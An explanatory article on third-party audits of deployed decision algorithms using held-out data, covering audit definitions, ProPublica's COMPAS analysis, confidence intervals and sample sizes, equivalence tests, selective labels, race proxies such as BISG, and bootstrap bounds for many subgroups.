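# Third-party audits of deployed algorithms using held-out data: methods, access, audit trails and law

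## What a third-party audit is and why held-out data matter

An algorithm audit evaluates an automated decision system so that someone can be held accountable for what the system does. Banks use such systems to judge loan applications, employers use them to sort job candidates, and judges in parts of the United States see an algorithm's estimate of whether a defendant will commit another crime. In a third-party audit, the evaluator is independent of both the company that built the system and the organisation that uses it. The organisation being audited is called the auditee.

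Outside auditors can seldom inspect the software, but they can still test it if they have its predictions for a set of people and can find out what later happened to them. The system must not have learned from those people's records. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes comparing predictions with outcomes across demographic groups as a common starting point for researchers. A hold-out audit relies only on such a set and does not inspect the model.

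### Three kinds of audit

Auditors in many industries divide audits into three kinds. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the international standard on checking how organisations run themselves, lists internal audits as first-party, a customer's audits of its supplier as second-party, and certification or regulatory inspections as third-party.

Writers on algorithms define the types of auditor differently. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the young auditing trade, defines a first-party auditor as one who works inside the company, a second-party auditor as a contractor, and a third-party auditor as one who has no contract with the audited company. The company pays its employees and contractors, and unless the contract provides otherwise, it can decide what they see and publish. An auditor without a contract has to find money elsewhere and sets its own questions,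 but usually sees much less.

Sources disagree about how to classify hired consultants. *1st 2nd 3rd party audits explained*, from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), counts an outside consultant who acts on a company's behalf as first-party. Under the definitions in *Who Audits the Auditors?* the same consultant is second-party, and Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Outsider Oversight* that some people would call the job a third-party audit. Sources also disagree about journalists and academics whom nobody hired. *Who Audits the Auditors?* treats them as typical third-party auditors, whereas Raji and colleagues, who value their work highly, note that by convention it is not regarded as auditing. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) follows that convention and requires an audit to have formal access to the system and end in a definite result,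 such as a pass or a fail.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* describes two disputes over hiring software that show how an audit's funding and terms affect whether people trust it. The company pymetrics engaged the researchers Wilson and Mislove, who examined its code, tested it on deliberately biased data and published their full method and results, so readers could check the work. Many researchers objected in an open letter when pymetrics marketed the study as a third-party audit, because the company had funded it and several of its employees were co-authors. HireVue, a competitor, hired the consultancy ORCAA. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the findings and of putting the report behind a nondisclosure agreement.

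Here, "third-party" means independent of both developer and operator, whether or not the auditor has formal access. This definition includes journalists and excludes the pymetrics study. Whether an outside firm can stay independent while the auditee pays its fee remains an open question in every law on the subject. Independence of any kind is still scarce in some parts of the field. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine how AI components work together in a larger system, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor and that over half of the documents named no auditor role at all. More than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals.

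### Training data, hold-out samples and the basic rates

Suppose a bank has records of 10,000 past loans. Each record contains what the applicant wrote on the form (income, debts, years in the current job) and the outcome, which is whether the applicant repaid or defaulted. The bank feeds 9,000 of these records, the training data, to a program that searches for patterns linking the form to the outcome. The result is a model that takes a new form and returns a prediction, such as "high risk of default" or "low risk". The bank keeps the other 1,000 records away from the program. These records and the model's predictions for them make up the hold-out sample.

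A model can score well on its training data by memorising it, so that score tends to overstate how well the model will do on new cases. In the extreme case, a model could store all 9,000 forms with their outcomes and look each one up. It would be right every time on those loans and useless for the next applicant. Real models learn some patterns that hold generally, but they also pick up accidents of the particular records, such as three defaulters who happened to share a postcode. These accidents raise the score on the training data but do not recur among new applicants. Statisticians call this overfitting, and testing the model on the hold-out sample reveals it.

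Say the 1,000 held-out loans come out like this:

| | Model says low risk (approve) | Model says high risk (refuse) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Defaulted | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The selection rate is the share of all people whom the model picks out for some treatment. If the treatment is approval, the rate is 780 out of 1,000, or 78%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the model wrongly marks as having it. The predicted outcome here is default, so the rate is 80 of the 800 who repaid, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the predicted outcome whom the model wrongly marks as not having it. The model rated 60 of the 200 who defaulted as low risk, or 30%.

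Overall accuracy, which is 86% here (860 correct predictions out of 1,000), does not show most of this. A model that approved everybody would score 80% on the same loans while missing every default. An auditor therefore calculates the rates separately for each group of interest. Anyone with the decisions can compute a selection rate on the day they are made, but error rates also require outcomes, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid.

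### ProPublica's audit of COMPAS

The best-known audit of this type concerns COMPAS, a score made by Northpointe (now equivant) that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. There was little independent evidence about such scores when the newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS in 2016. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* cites a 2013 review of 19 American risk tools. The validity of most of these tools had been examined in only one or two studies, often by the tool's own developers.

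Florida has strong open-records laws, and the sheriff of Broward County released the scores of all 18,610 people the county scored in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, since the county used COMPAS mainly to decide on pretrial release. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They checked a random sample of 400 cases and found that 3.75% of the matches were wrong, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. Following Northpointe's guide for users, they counted a person as reoffending if a new arrest came within two years. They did not count traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court date.

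Nobody at ProPublica saw the software's internal workings. But the county had issued each score before the outcome occurred, so those outcomes cannot have shaped the model behind it, and the Broward records could serve as a hold-out sample. The company, equivant, agrees that such a sample is needed. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, it faulted a 2018 academic study of COMPAS for lacking an independent validation sample.

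COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica read a score of 5 or more, which Northpointe labels medium or high, as "higher risk". For 7,214 people the records covered two full years, and the counts for the two largest groups were these:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low risk | 532 | 461 |
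| New arrest, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Selection rate (higher risk) | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| New arrests among those marked higher risk | 63% | 59% |

Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS rated black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among people with a new arrest, it rated white defendants as low risk far more often than black defendants. The cut-off does not explain the gap, because when ProPublica counted only the "high" scores, the false positive rates were 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants. In a regression that held prior crimes, age, gender and later reoffending constant, black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score.

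Northpointe reanalysed the data and, in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, rejected the finding of racial bias. It relied on a different measure, the positive predictive value (last row of the table). Among people COMPAS marked as higher risk, about the same share in each group were arrested again, so the label meant roughly the same thing regardless of race. According to ProPublica, the company dismissed the wrong predictions as being of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency" and attributed the gap in errors to the groups' different distributions of scores.

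There is real arithmetic behind that defence. Write *p* for the share of a group with a new arrest, PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. The definitions alone then give

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

In Broward County *p* was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the first factor was 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Even if COMPAS had had the same predictive value and false negative rate for both groups, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. When groups differ in *p*, no imperfect score can equalise all three measures, so someone has to choose which to equalise. ProPublica accepted the point about reoffending rates but kept its conclusion. The statistician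 Andrew Gelman told its reporters that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's, which seems the fairest short summary of the disagreement. Counting new arrests cannot determine which view a court should take.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, judged ProPublica's data analysis faulty and its case against COMPAS unproven. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later showed that the newsroom's data set contained too many reoffenders, 45.1% instead of the 36.2% that a consistent cut-off date gives. The mistake distorts the predictive values, which are calculated from people with and without a new arrest together. It hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated from only one of those groups. ProPublica's main finding concerned these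 rates, so this mistake does not overturn it.

Zaccour and colleagues attribute disputes of this kind largely to auditors' poor access. With better access, ProPublica would not have had to match records by name and birth date, but the main dispute would have remained, since the two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same records.

### Two meanings of "audit trail"

The literature uses "audit trail" to mean two things. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage and colleagues use it for a traceable log of the steps in a system's operation, and potentially in its design and testing. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023), Cherian and Candès cite that work for the phrase but apply it to a model's predictions on data held out from training. Their method for checking many groups at once requires only those predictions and the true outcomes.

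A log and a hold-out sample are not interchangeable, because they can record different things. A bank's log might show which version of the model handled a loan application and whether a loan officer overrode it, but not whether the borrower repaid. A hold-out sample includes repayment outcomes but may not show who changed the model or when. From here on, "audit trail" means the log, and the data Cherian and Candès refer to are the hold-out sample.

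### Outcomes and procedures

Laws that require an audit differ in what the auditor must find out. ProPublica audited outcomes when it examined how COMPAS affected the people it scored. An audit of procedures checks whether an organisation did what it had undertaken, or was obliged, to do. ISO's standard is mainly about procedures. Under it, an auditor may check an organisation against legal requirements or against policies the organisation wrote for itself.

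An auditee can pass an audit of its procedures and fail an audit of its model's results, or the reverse. If the bank's rules require a quarterly test of the loan model and a signed report to the board, an auditor of procedures will approve if every report is there. Those reports may show that the model wrongly refuses one group three times as often as another, which breaks no rule if the rules set no limit on the difference. Another bank may have skipped every test and still, by luck, have a model with equal error rates across groups.

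Some proposals combine the two. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want independent auditors to verify the safety and security claims of companies that build the most capable AI models, and to evaluate both the systems and the companies' practices against the companies' own stated policies, regulation and industry best practice. The auditors would see internal records and interview staff, which no hold-out audit requires. Brundage and colleagues warn that such auditing could become a checkbox exercise, the standing weakness of procedural audits. They still want auditors to examine procedures because, in their view, risk arises from how software, computing hardware and company governance work together, not from the models alone, and a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. Testing a single model in isolation therefore cannot settle all of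 a company's safety claims.

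## Measuring one disparity from a hold-out sample

The simplest hold-out audit compares one error rate in two groups. The calculation is short, but whether the result is meaningful depends mostly on choices the auditor makes before starting and on how the records were created.

### The steps of the audit

Before looking at any data, the auditor writes down which error rate to compare, between which groups, and how large a difference to tolerate. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a model that predicts reoffending has a false positive rate more than 5 percentage points higher in group A than in group B. This tolerance cannot be derived statistically. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, suggest taking it from the practice the system replaces, such as the existing standard of care in a hospital.

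The auditor also needs to choose the reference rate in advance. Comparing group A with everyone, instead of with group B, gives a smaller gap from the same records because "everyone" includes group A. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) sets out a protocol that fixes every such choice beforehand, since choices made after seeing the data make the test's stated error rates unreliable. Searching many groups for a gap creates the same problem on a larger scale.

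Singh and colleagues then draw people at random from each group separately, so that the smaller group is large enough to measure. The auditor obtains the model's prediction for each person, either from the auditee's records or by submitting the person's details to the model, and then adds the person's true outcome and group. The auditor excludes people who did reoffend, since they cannot be false positives. Suppose this leaves 400 people in group A and 800 in group B, and the model wrongly marked 120 of the 400 (30%) and 176 of the 800 (22%). The gap is 8 percentage points.

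Another random sample would have given a somewhat different gap. The standard error measures how much the gap typically varies from sample to sample:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A}+\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.30\times0.70}{400}+\frac{0.22\times0.78}{800}}\approx 0.027$$

For each group, *p* is the false positive rate and *n* is the number of people without the outcome. The 95% confidence interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.7 to 13.3 points. If the auditor drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap.

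The auditor can now state that the model makes more false alarms about group A, but not that the gap exceeds the tolerance, because the interval includes values below 5 points. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) stresses this difference between a detectable gap and an unacceptable one. To test whether the gap is unacceptable, the auditor subtracts the tolerance from the gap and divides by the standard error. The result is (8 − 5)/2.7, or about 1.1, well below the 1.64 that a one-sided test at the usual 5% level requires.

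ProPublica's COMPAS counts give a 21.4-point gap in false positive rates between black and white defendants, and the same formula gives an interval of about 18.2 to 24.5 points. Singh and colleagues list ProPublica's audit among those that did not report this uncertainty, apparently because their data sets were large. An interval would not have changed the dispute with Northpointe, which was not about sampling error.

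Auditors of prices usually fit a regression instead of comparing two rates, and their software's default standard errors can be misleading. Huang and Hooker point out that the textbook formula behind them assumes random noise in the prices, whereas a pricing algorithm always returns the same price for the same customer. When they corrected the formula for quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers, the standard errors grew or shrank by a factor of up to 2.6. Comparing two rates avoids this problem because chance enters only through which people are sampled.

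### How many people an audit needs

Suppose the auditor had received only a quarter of the data, 100 people in group A and 200 in group B, with the same rates of 30% and 22%. The gap would still be 8 points, but the interval would run from about −2.7 to 18.7. The model might then have the same false alarm rate for both groups, or even a higher rate for group B. The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so a quarter of the data doubles it.

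For two groups of equal size *n*, with rates near *p*, the number needed for a margin *m* is

$$n=2\,p(1-p)\left(\frac{1.96}{m}\right)^2$$

With rates near 25% and a margin of 2 points, *n* is about 3,600 per group, counting only people without the outcome. If half of each group reoffends, the auditor needs about 7,200 records per group, or 14,400 in all.

An auditor who wants to prove that a gap exceeds a tolerance should plan for that instead. Singh and colleagues give a formula that also takes in the power of the test, which is its chance of detecting a violation that really exists. For equal groups, it comes to

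$$n=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\left[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\right]}{(\tau-U)^2}$$

where *τ* is the gap the auditor expects, *U* the tolerance, and the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% significance level and 80% power. If the true rates are 30% and 22%, showing that the gap is above zero takes about 470 people without the outcome in each group. Showing that it is above 5 points takes about 3,300. The nearer the true gap lies to the tolerance, the more an auditor has to spend to prove anything.

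The sample size needed also depends on the measure. In an income-prediction example, Singh and colleagues needed about 1.6 times as many people to compare true positive rates (the share of people with the outcome whom the model correctly identifies) as to compare selection rates, which use everyone in the sample.

### Why finding no disparity proves little

With the smaller sample, a conventional test would show no statistically significant difference. An auditee might present that as evidence of no disparity, though a true gap of 15 points would fit the data just as well as no gap. The test rejects the assumption that the groups are equal only when the evidence against it is strong, and a small sample may not provide that evidence even if the gap is real.

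Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare this starting assumption to a legal presumption, where the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to overturn it. If an auditor must prove a violation, the company gains by handing over as little data as it can. They find this incentive in New York City's law on hiring software, which they read as requiring statistically significant audits without specifying which presumption applies. No amount of data can confirm a presumption of equality with statistical significance.

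An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor presumes that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and the model passes only if the data show otherwise. The method comes from drug regulation, where manufacturers use it to show that two versions of a medicine act alike. The auditor calculates a 90% interval for the gap, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each direction. Huang and Hooker derive three verdicts from this interval. The model passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance on either side of zero and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. If the interval straddles a limit, the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass.

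In the example with 400 and 800 people, the 90% interval runs from 3.5 to 12.5 points. The model fails at a tolerance of 2 points and passes at 15, while at 5 the auditor needs more data. The verdict on the same records depends on the tolerance, which is a good reason to set the tolerance before anyone has seen the records.

Passing the equivalence test certifies a model in the sense that it provides statistical evidence that the disparity lies within a stated bound. A model with identical false positive rates of 25% in both groups needs about 1,300 people without the outcome in each group to have an 80% chance of passing at a tolerance of 5 points. A small organisation, such as a small lender, may never have that many, however fair its model. Cen and Alur therefore leave the choice of presumption to the context. Singh and colleagues think the conventional test suits external auditors, who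 want to be able to declare a model unfair, while a company's internal auditors may prefer the equivalence test. But if a law requires assurance that a system is fair, only the equivalence test can provide it.

Tang and colleagues add that a test can also serve as an early warning. An auditor who only wants to decide where to investigate further may reasonably accept more false alarms to miss fewer real violations. A test set up that way should not then serve as proof of a violation.

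### Overlap with training data

All these calculations assume that the model was not trained on data from anyone in the sample. Overlap between the sample and the training data can hide a disparity as well as inflate accuracy. Suppose half the people in each group were in the training data and the model had memorised their outcomes. It would make no mistakes about them, so the false positive rate would fall from 30% to 15% for group A and from 22% to 11% for group B, and the gap would shrink from 8 points to 4. If the training data included half of group A but nobody from group B, group A would appear to be the better-treated group, with a rate of 15% against 22%.

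A separate sample excludes the records developers used to choose between candidate models and set cut-offs, as well as those used for training, because a model can fit any of these data too closely. In their simulated audits, Zaccour and colleagues gave the developer 70% of the records for training, tuning and validation and kept the other 30% for the auditor. They repeated the random split 100 times so that the result would not depend on a single split. If a person applied for a loan twice, a random split can put one application in each part, so the auditor should divide the data by person rather than by application.

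An outside auditor usually has to rely on the company's account of which records it used to build the model. Cases whose outcomes came after the company finished the model, like those in Broward County, are safer to test on because the company couldn't have used those outcomes to build it. Even a sample the company didn't use to build the model becomes a less reliable test if the company keeps adjusting the model to do well on it.

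### Who is in the sample

The interval applies to the population from which the auditor drew the sample. Singh and colleagues define the target population as the people who will be subject to the model's predictions, such as everyone who applies for loans in the area a lender serves. If the auditor can sample only part of that population, the conclusion applies only to that part.

Every quote in Huang and Hooker's insurance data was for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. All 34 insurers failed the equivalence test. They charged this customer between $34 and $158 more a year in zip codes with a non-white majority than in majority-white ones of comparable risk. That is strong evidence about her premiums, but it does not show what a driver with poor credit would pay. Huang and Hooker present the figures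 as an illustration of their method, not as a judgment of any company.

An audit can also be distorted if the people who decline to take part differ from those who agree, or if the auditor defines the outcome differently from the model's developers. For example, a model built to predict any new arrest may appear to perform quite differently if the auditor counts only convictions.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

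A bank has no repayment outcomes for the applicants it refused. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are observed. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the formal treatment in machine learning to 2017, but medical statisticians had described the same problem by 1983 as verification bias. In their case, only patients whom a doctor sends for the definitive test get a definitive diagnosis. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further cases in hiring, child welfare, policing, content moderation and wildlife conservation.

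The effect can hide a disparity or reverse it. Suppose the 400 people in group A and the 800 in group B are loan applicants who would all repay, and the model again wrongly marks 120 (30%) and 176 (22%) of them as high risk. If the bank refuses everyone the model marks, it sees repayments only from people rated low risk, and the measured false positive rate is zero in both groups. Suppose instead that loan officers overrule the model and lend to 12 of the 120 in group A and 88 of the 176 in group B. The auditor then finds 12 false positives among 292 repaid loans in group A (4%) and 88 among 712 in group B (12%). The measured rate is now higher for group B, although the true rate is higher for group A. A larger sample would make these estimates more precise without correcting the error.

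Lenders often use the records of people who got loans to predict how refused applicants would have behaved. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes a version of this practice, known as reject inference, and explains that it requires an assumption because the data alone do not determine any disparity that depends on true outcomes. The usual assumption is that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded details would have behaved alike. It fails if a loan officer noticed something in an interview that never reached the file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range of possible values for cases where decision-makers have such private knowledge. A single figure requires the usual assumption and also that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval.

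The second requirement is easy to overlook. It fails if officers refuse every applicant of a certain kind, because no approved applicants can then stand in for them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail in this situation, even when the file holds everything the decision-maker knew.

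The most reliable remedy is to observe outcomes for people chosen at random. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) normally learns whether a taxpayer underpaid only if it examines the return, but each year it also examines a small random sample of returns in detail. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used nearly 72,000 of these examinations to work out what the IRS would have found if it had selected taxpayers in other ways. A bank could do something similar by approving a few applicants at random, though some of those loans would go bad. An auditor without such data can still compare selection rates.

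### Group membership guessed from names and addresses

American lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race, except for mortgages. Auditors and regulators therefore often guess it. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census figures on surnames with figures on where people live:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{black}\mid s,g)}{\Pr(\text{white}\mid s,g)}=\frac{\Pr(\text{black}\mid s)}{\Pr(\text{white}\mid s)}\times\frac{\Pr(g\mid\text{black})}{\Pr(g\mid\text{white})}$$

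Here *s* is a surname and *g* a place, and the same relation holds for any other pair of groups. Suppose half the people with some surname are black and half are white, and a neighbourhood contains 3 in every 100,000 black Americans but 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. A person with that surname who lives there then has odds of 1 × 3, or 3 to 1, of being black, a probability of 75%. The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated within a racial group, although relatives with the same name often live near one another.

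If the errors were random, guessing would only shrink the gap. In the running example, if 20% of the people labelled A really belong to B, and 10% of those labelled B really belong to A, the measured rates become 28.4% and 22.8%, and the 8-point gap shrinks to 5.6 points. But real errors are not random, because the guess depends on where people live, and so do incomes, prices and loan decisions.

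Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) measured both effects in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. They took 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race, guessed each voter's race with a version of BISG that also uses first names, and matched the voters to average car insurance premiums by zip code, age and gender. The method classed 140,072 of the 433,825 black voters as white. With self-reported race, black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters. Mixing the groups would by itself have cut that gap to $1.71, but the gap with guessed race was $3.42. The errors were correlated with the racial make-up and wealth of neighbourhoods, which were also correlated with premiums, and this widened the measured gap by more than the mixing shrank it.

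In small-business lending, by contrast, BISG understated the disparity. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, studied about 12,000 applicants on an online loan marketplace. The approval rate for non-black applicants was 1.3 percentage points higher than for black applicants when the researchers inferred race with BISG, and 2.3 points higher when they inferred it from LinkedIn photographs. BISG therefore understated the photograph-based gap by 43%. Photographs are also a proxy, but in a separate set of loans they matched self-reported race much better than BISG did (a correlation of 0.87 against 0.52). Greenwald and colleagues also warn that lenders who know a regulator uses BISG can improve their measured record by approving more people whom BISG classifies as black, whether or not those people are black.

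More data will not remove these errors. Analysts usually either assign a person to a group if the estimated probability of membership passes a cut-off, or count the person fractionally, for example as 0.75 of a black applicant and 0.25 of a white one. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) found that the first method's bias depends on the cut-off. In *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) explain that under realistic conditions neither method approaches the true gap as the sample grows. In a test on Los Angeles mortgage data, their estimator cut the error in the ratio of black to white approval rates from 10.6 points to 2.2. The estimator relies on the assumption that, among people of the same race, the information used to guess race is unrelated to approval. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation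 when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes earlier findings that a more accurate proxy for race does not always give a more accurate estimate of the disparity.

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) concludes that proxies alone generally cannot identify the true disparity, only a range that contains it. That range can be too wide to use, but a small set of people whose race is known helps to narrow it. Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, use such a set to check two conditions. Among people with the same guessed probability of belonging to a group, actual members should have the higher error rate, and among people of the same actual group, the error rate should rise with the guessed probability. When both hold, fractional counting gives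 a lower bound on the true disparity, and the slope of a regression on the guessed probability gives an upper bound. In tests on voter records, the resulting range was up to 5.5 times narrower than with earlier methods.

In the tax study, the researchers could not have told from proxies alone whether the IRS, which does not record race, examined black taxpayers more or less often than others. By matching some returns to self-reported race and checking the two conditions, Elzayn and colleagues established that the IRS examined black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, a wide range but one well above equal rates.

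### Cause and legal fault

Finding the cause of a valid disparity takes more than comparing examination rates. The IRS did not know taxpayers' race, so it could hardly have selected them by race. To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues simulated other selection rules for people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The agency's main program for these claimants looked for overclaimed credits. If it had looked for the largest total underpayment instead, it would have examined black claimants less often than others, because the largest underpayments came from claimants who hid business income, and these claimants were disproportionately not black. Much of the disparity among claimants therefore came from a policy decision about which kind of error to pursue.

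Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral rule that falls much harder on a protected group can be discriminatory even if it never uses race. A measured gap is therefore relevant evidence, but it seldom settles whether a company is legally at fault. According to Greenwald and colleagues, federal examiners start by comparing a lender's approval rates across groups. Without information on risk, they do not expect the difference to be zero, but they investigate more closely if the gap is wide. Much then depends on which differences between customers count as legitimate. Insurers disputed the Illinois figures on this point, arguing that the state's average loss costs were a poor stand-in for each company's own estimate of risk.

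Cen and Alur add that tests of inputs and outputs cannot reveal what the developers intended, and may not show how to correct the model. None of the 120 people in group A could learn from the 8-point gap why the model marked them, or use it as grounds to have the decision reversed.

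## Testing many groups at once

A comparison of two groups can miss a disparity that affects only part of each. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which half of a population is black and half is white, and half of each race is male. A model selects every black man and every white woman, and nobody else. It selects 50% of each race and 50% of each sex, so an audit by race or by sex alone would show no disparity, even though the model selects no black women or white men. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party, although it can happen without anyone intending it.

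They found similar violations when they trained models on real data with standard methods. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), later experiments by Kearns and co-authors showed that common techniques for making models fairer often equalise rates for each attribute separately but leave substantial gaps between groups defined by combinations of attributes.

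An audit can also test combinations of attributes, but the number of groups grows quickly as attributes are added. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 groups from six attributes that matter in European discrimination law, excluding age. An audit of 6,781 people would average fewer than three people per group.

An auditor also cannot demand equality for every conceivable group. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect model fails the group made up of the people it got wrong, so they search only groups that a simple rule on protected attributes can define. To find the worst-treated group, the auditor can train a second model to predict the first model's decisions from race, sex and age alone. If the second model does better than guessing, the people it picks out are a group that the first model treats differently.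 Kearns and colleagues proved that no fast method can always find such a group when there are many attributes, but ordinary learning programs often find one in practice.

### False alarms

Searching many groups also turns up apparent disparities that are due to chance. Suppose an auditor tests 58 groups separately at the 5% level and the model treats all of them equally. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the auditor should expect about three false alarms. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 95%.

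Cherian and Candès separate certification from flagging, which names the groups whose disparity exceeds a tolerance, because the two tasks call for different protection against such errors. Both use the same definition of a disparity:

$$\epsilon(G)=\mathbb{E}\left[L(f(X),Y)\mid (X,Y)\in G\right]-\theta$$

Here *G* is a group, *f(X)* is the model's prediction for a person with details *X*, and *Y* is the true outcome. The loss *L* gives each prediction a score, and the expectation 𝔼 is the average score in the group. The auditor compares that average with the target *θ*. To audit false positive rates, the auditor keeps only people without the outcome and sets *L* to 1 for anyone the model marks as high risk and to 0 for everyone else. The average is then the group's false positive rate, and *θ* can be the rate for all groups together. Other choices of *L* and *θ* give selection rates, predictive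 values and most other common measures.

### Bounds that hold for all groups together

If an audit computes 58 ordinary 95% intervals, about three should miss the true disparity. A certificate needs simultaneous bounds, which have a 95% chance of all being right. The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to get them. It divides the 5% by 58, which widens each margin from 1.96 standard errors to about 3.33. These margins are wider than necessary when groups overlap, because an unrepresentative sample of black men under 25 also shifts the rates for black men and for everyone under 25.

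Cherian and Candès account for the overlap with the bootstrap, a method that imitates the drawing of new samples by resampling the one at hand:

1. Draw *n* records at random from the *n* in the hold-out sample, returning each record before the next draw. Some people appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Recalculate every group's disparity, and the target too if it came from the sample.
3. Subtract each group's original disparity from its new one.
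4. Keep only the largest of these differences.
5. Repeat the process, say 500 times, and find the value that 95% of the kept differences do not exceed. Call it *t\**.
6. Subtract *t\** from every group's original disparity to get its lower bound.

If the largest error is below *t\**, so are all the others, so the auditor can use the same *t\** for every group. When the harm is a high rate, as with false positives, the auditor needs upper bounds and adds a margin instead of subtracting one. For two-sided intervals, the auditor keeps the largest absolute difference in step 4.

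### Why small groups break the simple version

In a group of four people, replacing one person can change the error rate by 25 percentage points. The largest difference in step 4 will therefore nearly always come from a tiny group, and step 6 would apply that group's margin to groups with thousands of members. The bootstrap also cannot estimate *t\** reliably when there are many tiny groups.

Cherian and Candès first multiply each difference by roughly the square of the group's share of the sample, which stops tiny groups from dominating. The auditor must later undo this by dividing *t\** by the squared share, and the margins become far too wide. A group with a tenth of the sample gets a margin 100 times as wide as a group containing everybody, when the usual square-root rule calls for only 3.2 times. They therefore also divide each difference by a scale factor before picking the largest.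 The final bound is

$$\epsilon_{\text{lb}}(G)=\hat\epsilon(G)-t^*\,\frac{\hat s(G)}{\mathbb{P}_n(G)^2}$$

with the scale factor

$$\hat s(G)=\max\{\mathbb{P}_n(G),\,p_*\}^{3/2}\left(\frac{\mathbb{P}_n(G)}{\mathbb{P}_n(G)+w_0}\,\hat\sigma_G+\frac{w_0}{\mathbb{P}_n(G)+w_0}\,\hat\sigma\right)$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\epsilon_{\text{lb}}(G)$ | Lower bound on the group's true disparity |
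| $\hat\epsilon(G)$ | The group's disparity in the hold-out sample |
| $\mathbb{P}_n(G)$ | The group's share of the hold-out sample |
| $t^*$ | The 95th percentile from step 5, after the rescaling |
| $p_*$ | A minimum share, 1% in their examples, below which the scale factor stops shrinking |
| $\hat\sigma_G$ | An estimate of how much the group's own disparity varies by chance |
| $\hat\sigma$ | The standard deviation of the loss in the whole sample |
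| $w_0$ | A weight that moves the bracket from $\hat\sigma_G$ towards $\hat\sigma$ |

Estimates of $\hat\sigma_G$ can be poor in small samples, so Cherian and Candès recommend an infinite $w_0$ unless the differences in variability are critical. The bracket then equals $\hat\sigma$, and for any group above 1% of the sample the margin simplifies to $t^*\hat\sigma/\sqrt{\mathbb{P}_n(G)}$, which follows the square-root rule. Below 1%, the margin widens much faster as the group shrinks. A group with 0.1% of the sample gets a margin 1,000 times that of the whole sample, so its bound is practically useless.

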